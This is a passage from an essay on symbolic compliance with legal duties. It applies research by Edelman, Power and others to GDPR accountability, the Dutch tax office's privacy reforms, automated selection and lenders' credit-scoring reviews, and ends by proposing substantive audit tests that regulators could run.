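Companies may also respond to questions by preparing good answers instead of making good decisions. American civil rights laws banned discrimination but left unclear what compliance required. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman showed that employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and written policies, which signalled compliance whether or not they changed who got hired. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues found that American judges had increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without checking whether they worked.

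Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made the related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls and not the work itself, so the organisation learns to produce whatever they can check. Ari Ezra Waldman, an American privacy scholar, applied Edelman's theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2019) and argued that privacy officers, assessments and audit trails can replace actual protection.

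Articles 5(2) and 24 impose the kind of open-ended duty that Edelman had in mind. A lender could appoint an owner for its scoring system, complete a DPIA and log every letter, yet still have reviewers who uphold every refusal.

The Dutch tax office is a useful case because its regulator kept checking on it after the fines. For 2025 the office aimed to register all its processing in the second quarter, check which processes needed a DPIA in the third, and complete every mandatory DPIA in the fourth. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), a letter based on interviews with 32 people, found that a central team increasingly monitored progress but monitored quality less. It was still unclear who decides when colleagues disagree about what the GDPR requires. The tax office has until 1 June 2027 to solve these problems, more than five years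 after the second fine.

The regulator had also asked whether the office's automated selection tools comply with Article 22, but could not tell from the information it received. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) summarises the regulator's concerns that the office might be unable to show that its selection criteria were objective, did not regularly investigate possible discrimination, and could not always demonstrate meaningful human involvement after a selection.

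This is probably not deliberate pretence. The regulator recognised real improvements, and many of the staff it interviewed were overworked. But the targets counted registers and DPIAs, while the scandal's main question, whether the office's models treat people fairly, was still unanswered.

Other evidence is less discouraging. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, compared diversity measures at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Women and Black employees made broader gains in management after employers assigned responsibility for diversity, for example to a committee or a dedicated member of staff, than after employers introduced diversity training. Committed employers may have been more likely to assign responsibility, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the study gives some support for naming an owner who has to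 produce results, and little for relying on a training course.

Records can also be useful even if an organisation first kept them for show. The Dutch regulator could not establish when one monthly overview of applicants by nationality had ended, because the tax office had deleted the results of its nationality searches. A log that nobody reads in 2026 may let an investigator find the people affected in 2029, provided staff have not tidied it up before an audit. Some respondents told Chappidi and colleagues that this happens.

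Regulators can look beyond the paperwork, unlike the judges in Edelman's study. An authority could rerun the archived scorecard on 200 of the lender's refusals and telephone the applicants to check the main facts. It could also submit invented challenges and see whether reviewers notice the mistakes in them. A lender with an excellent policy and careless reviewers would fail both tests. These tests take far more work than reading a DPIA, so an authority can apply them to only a few organisations a year. It would have to choose some of those at random to reach lenders whose applicants never complain.
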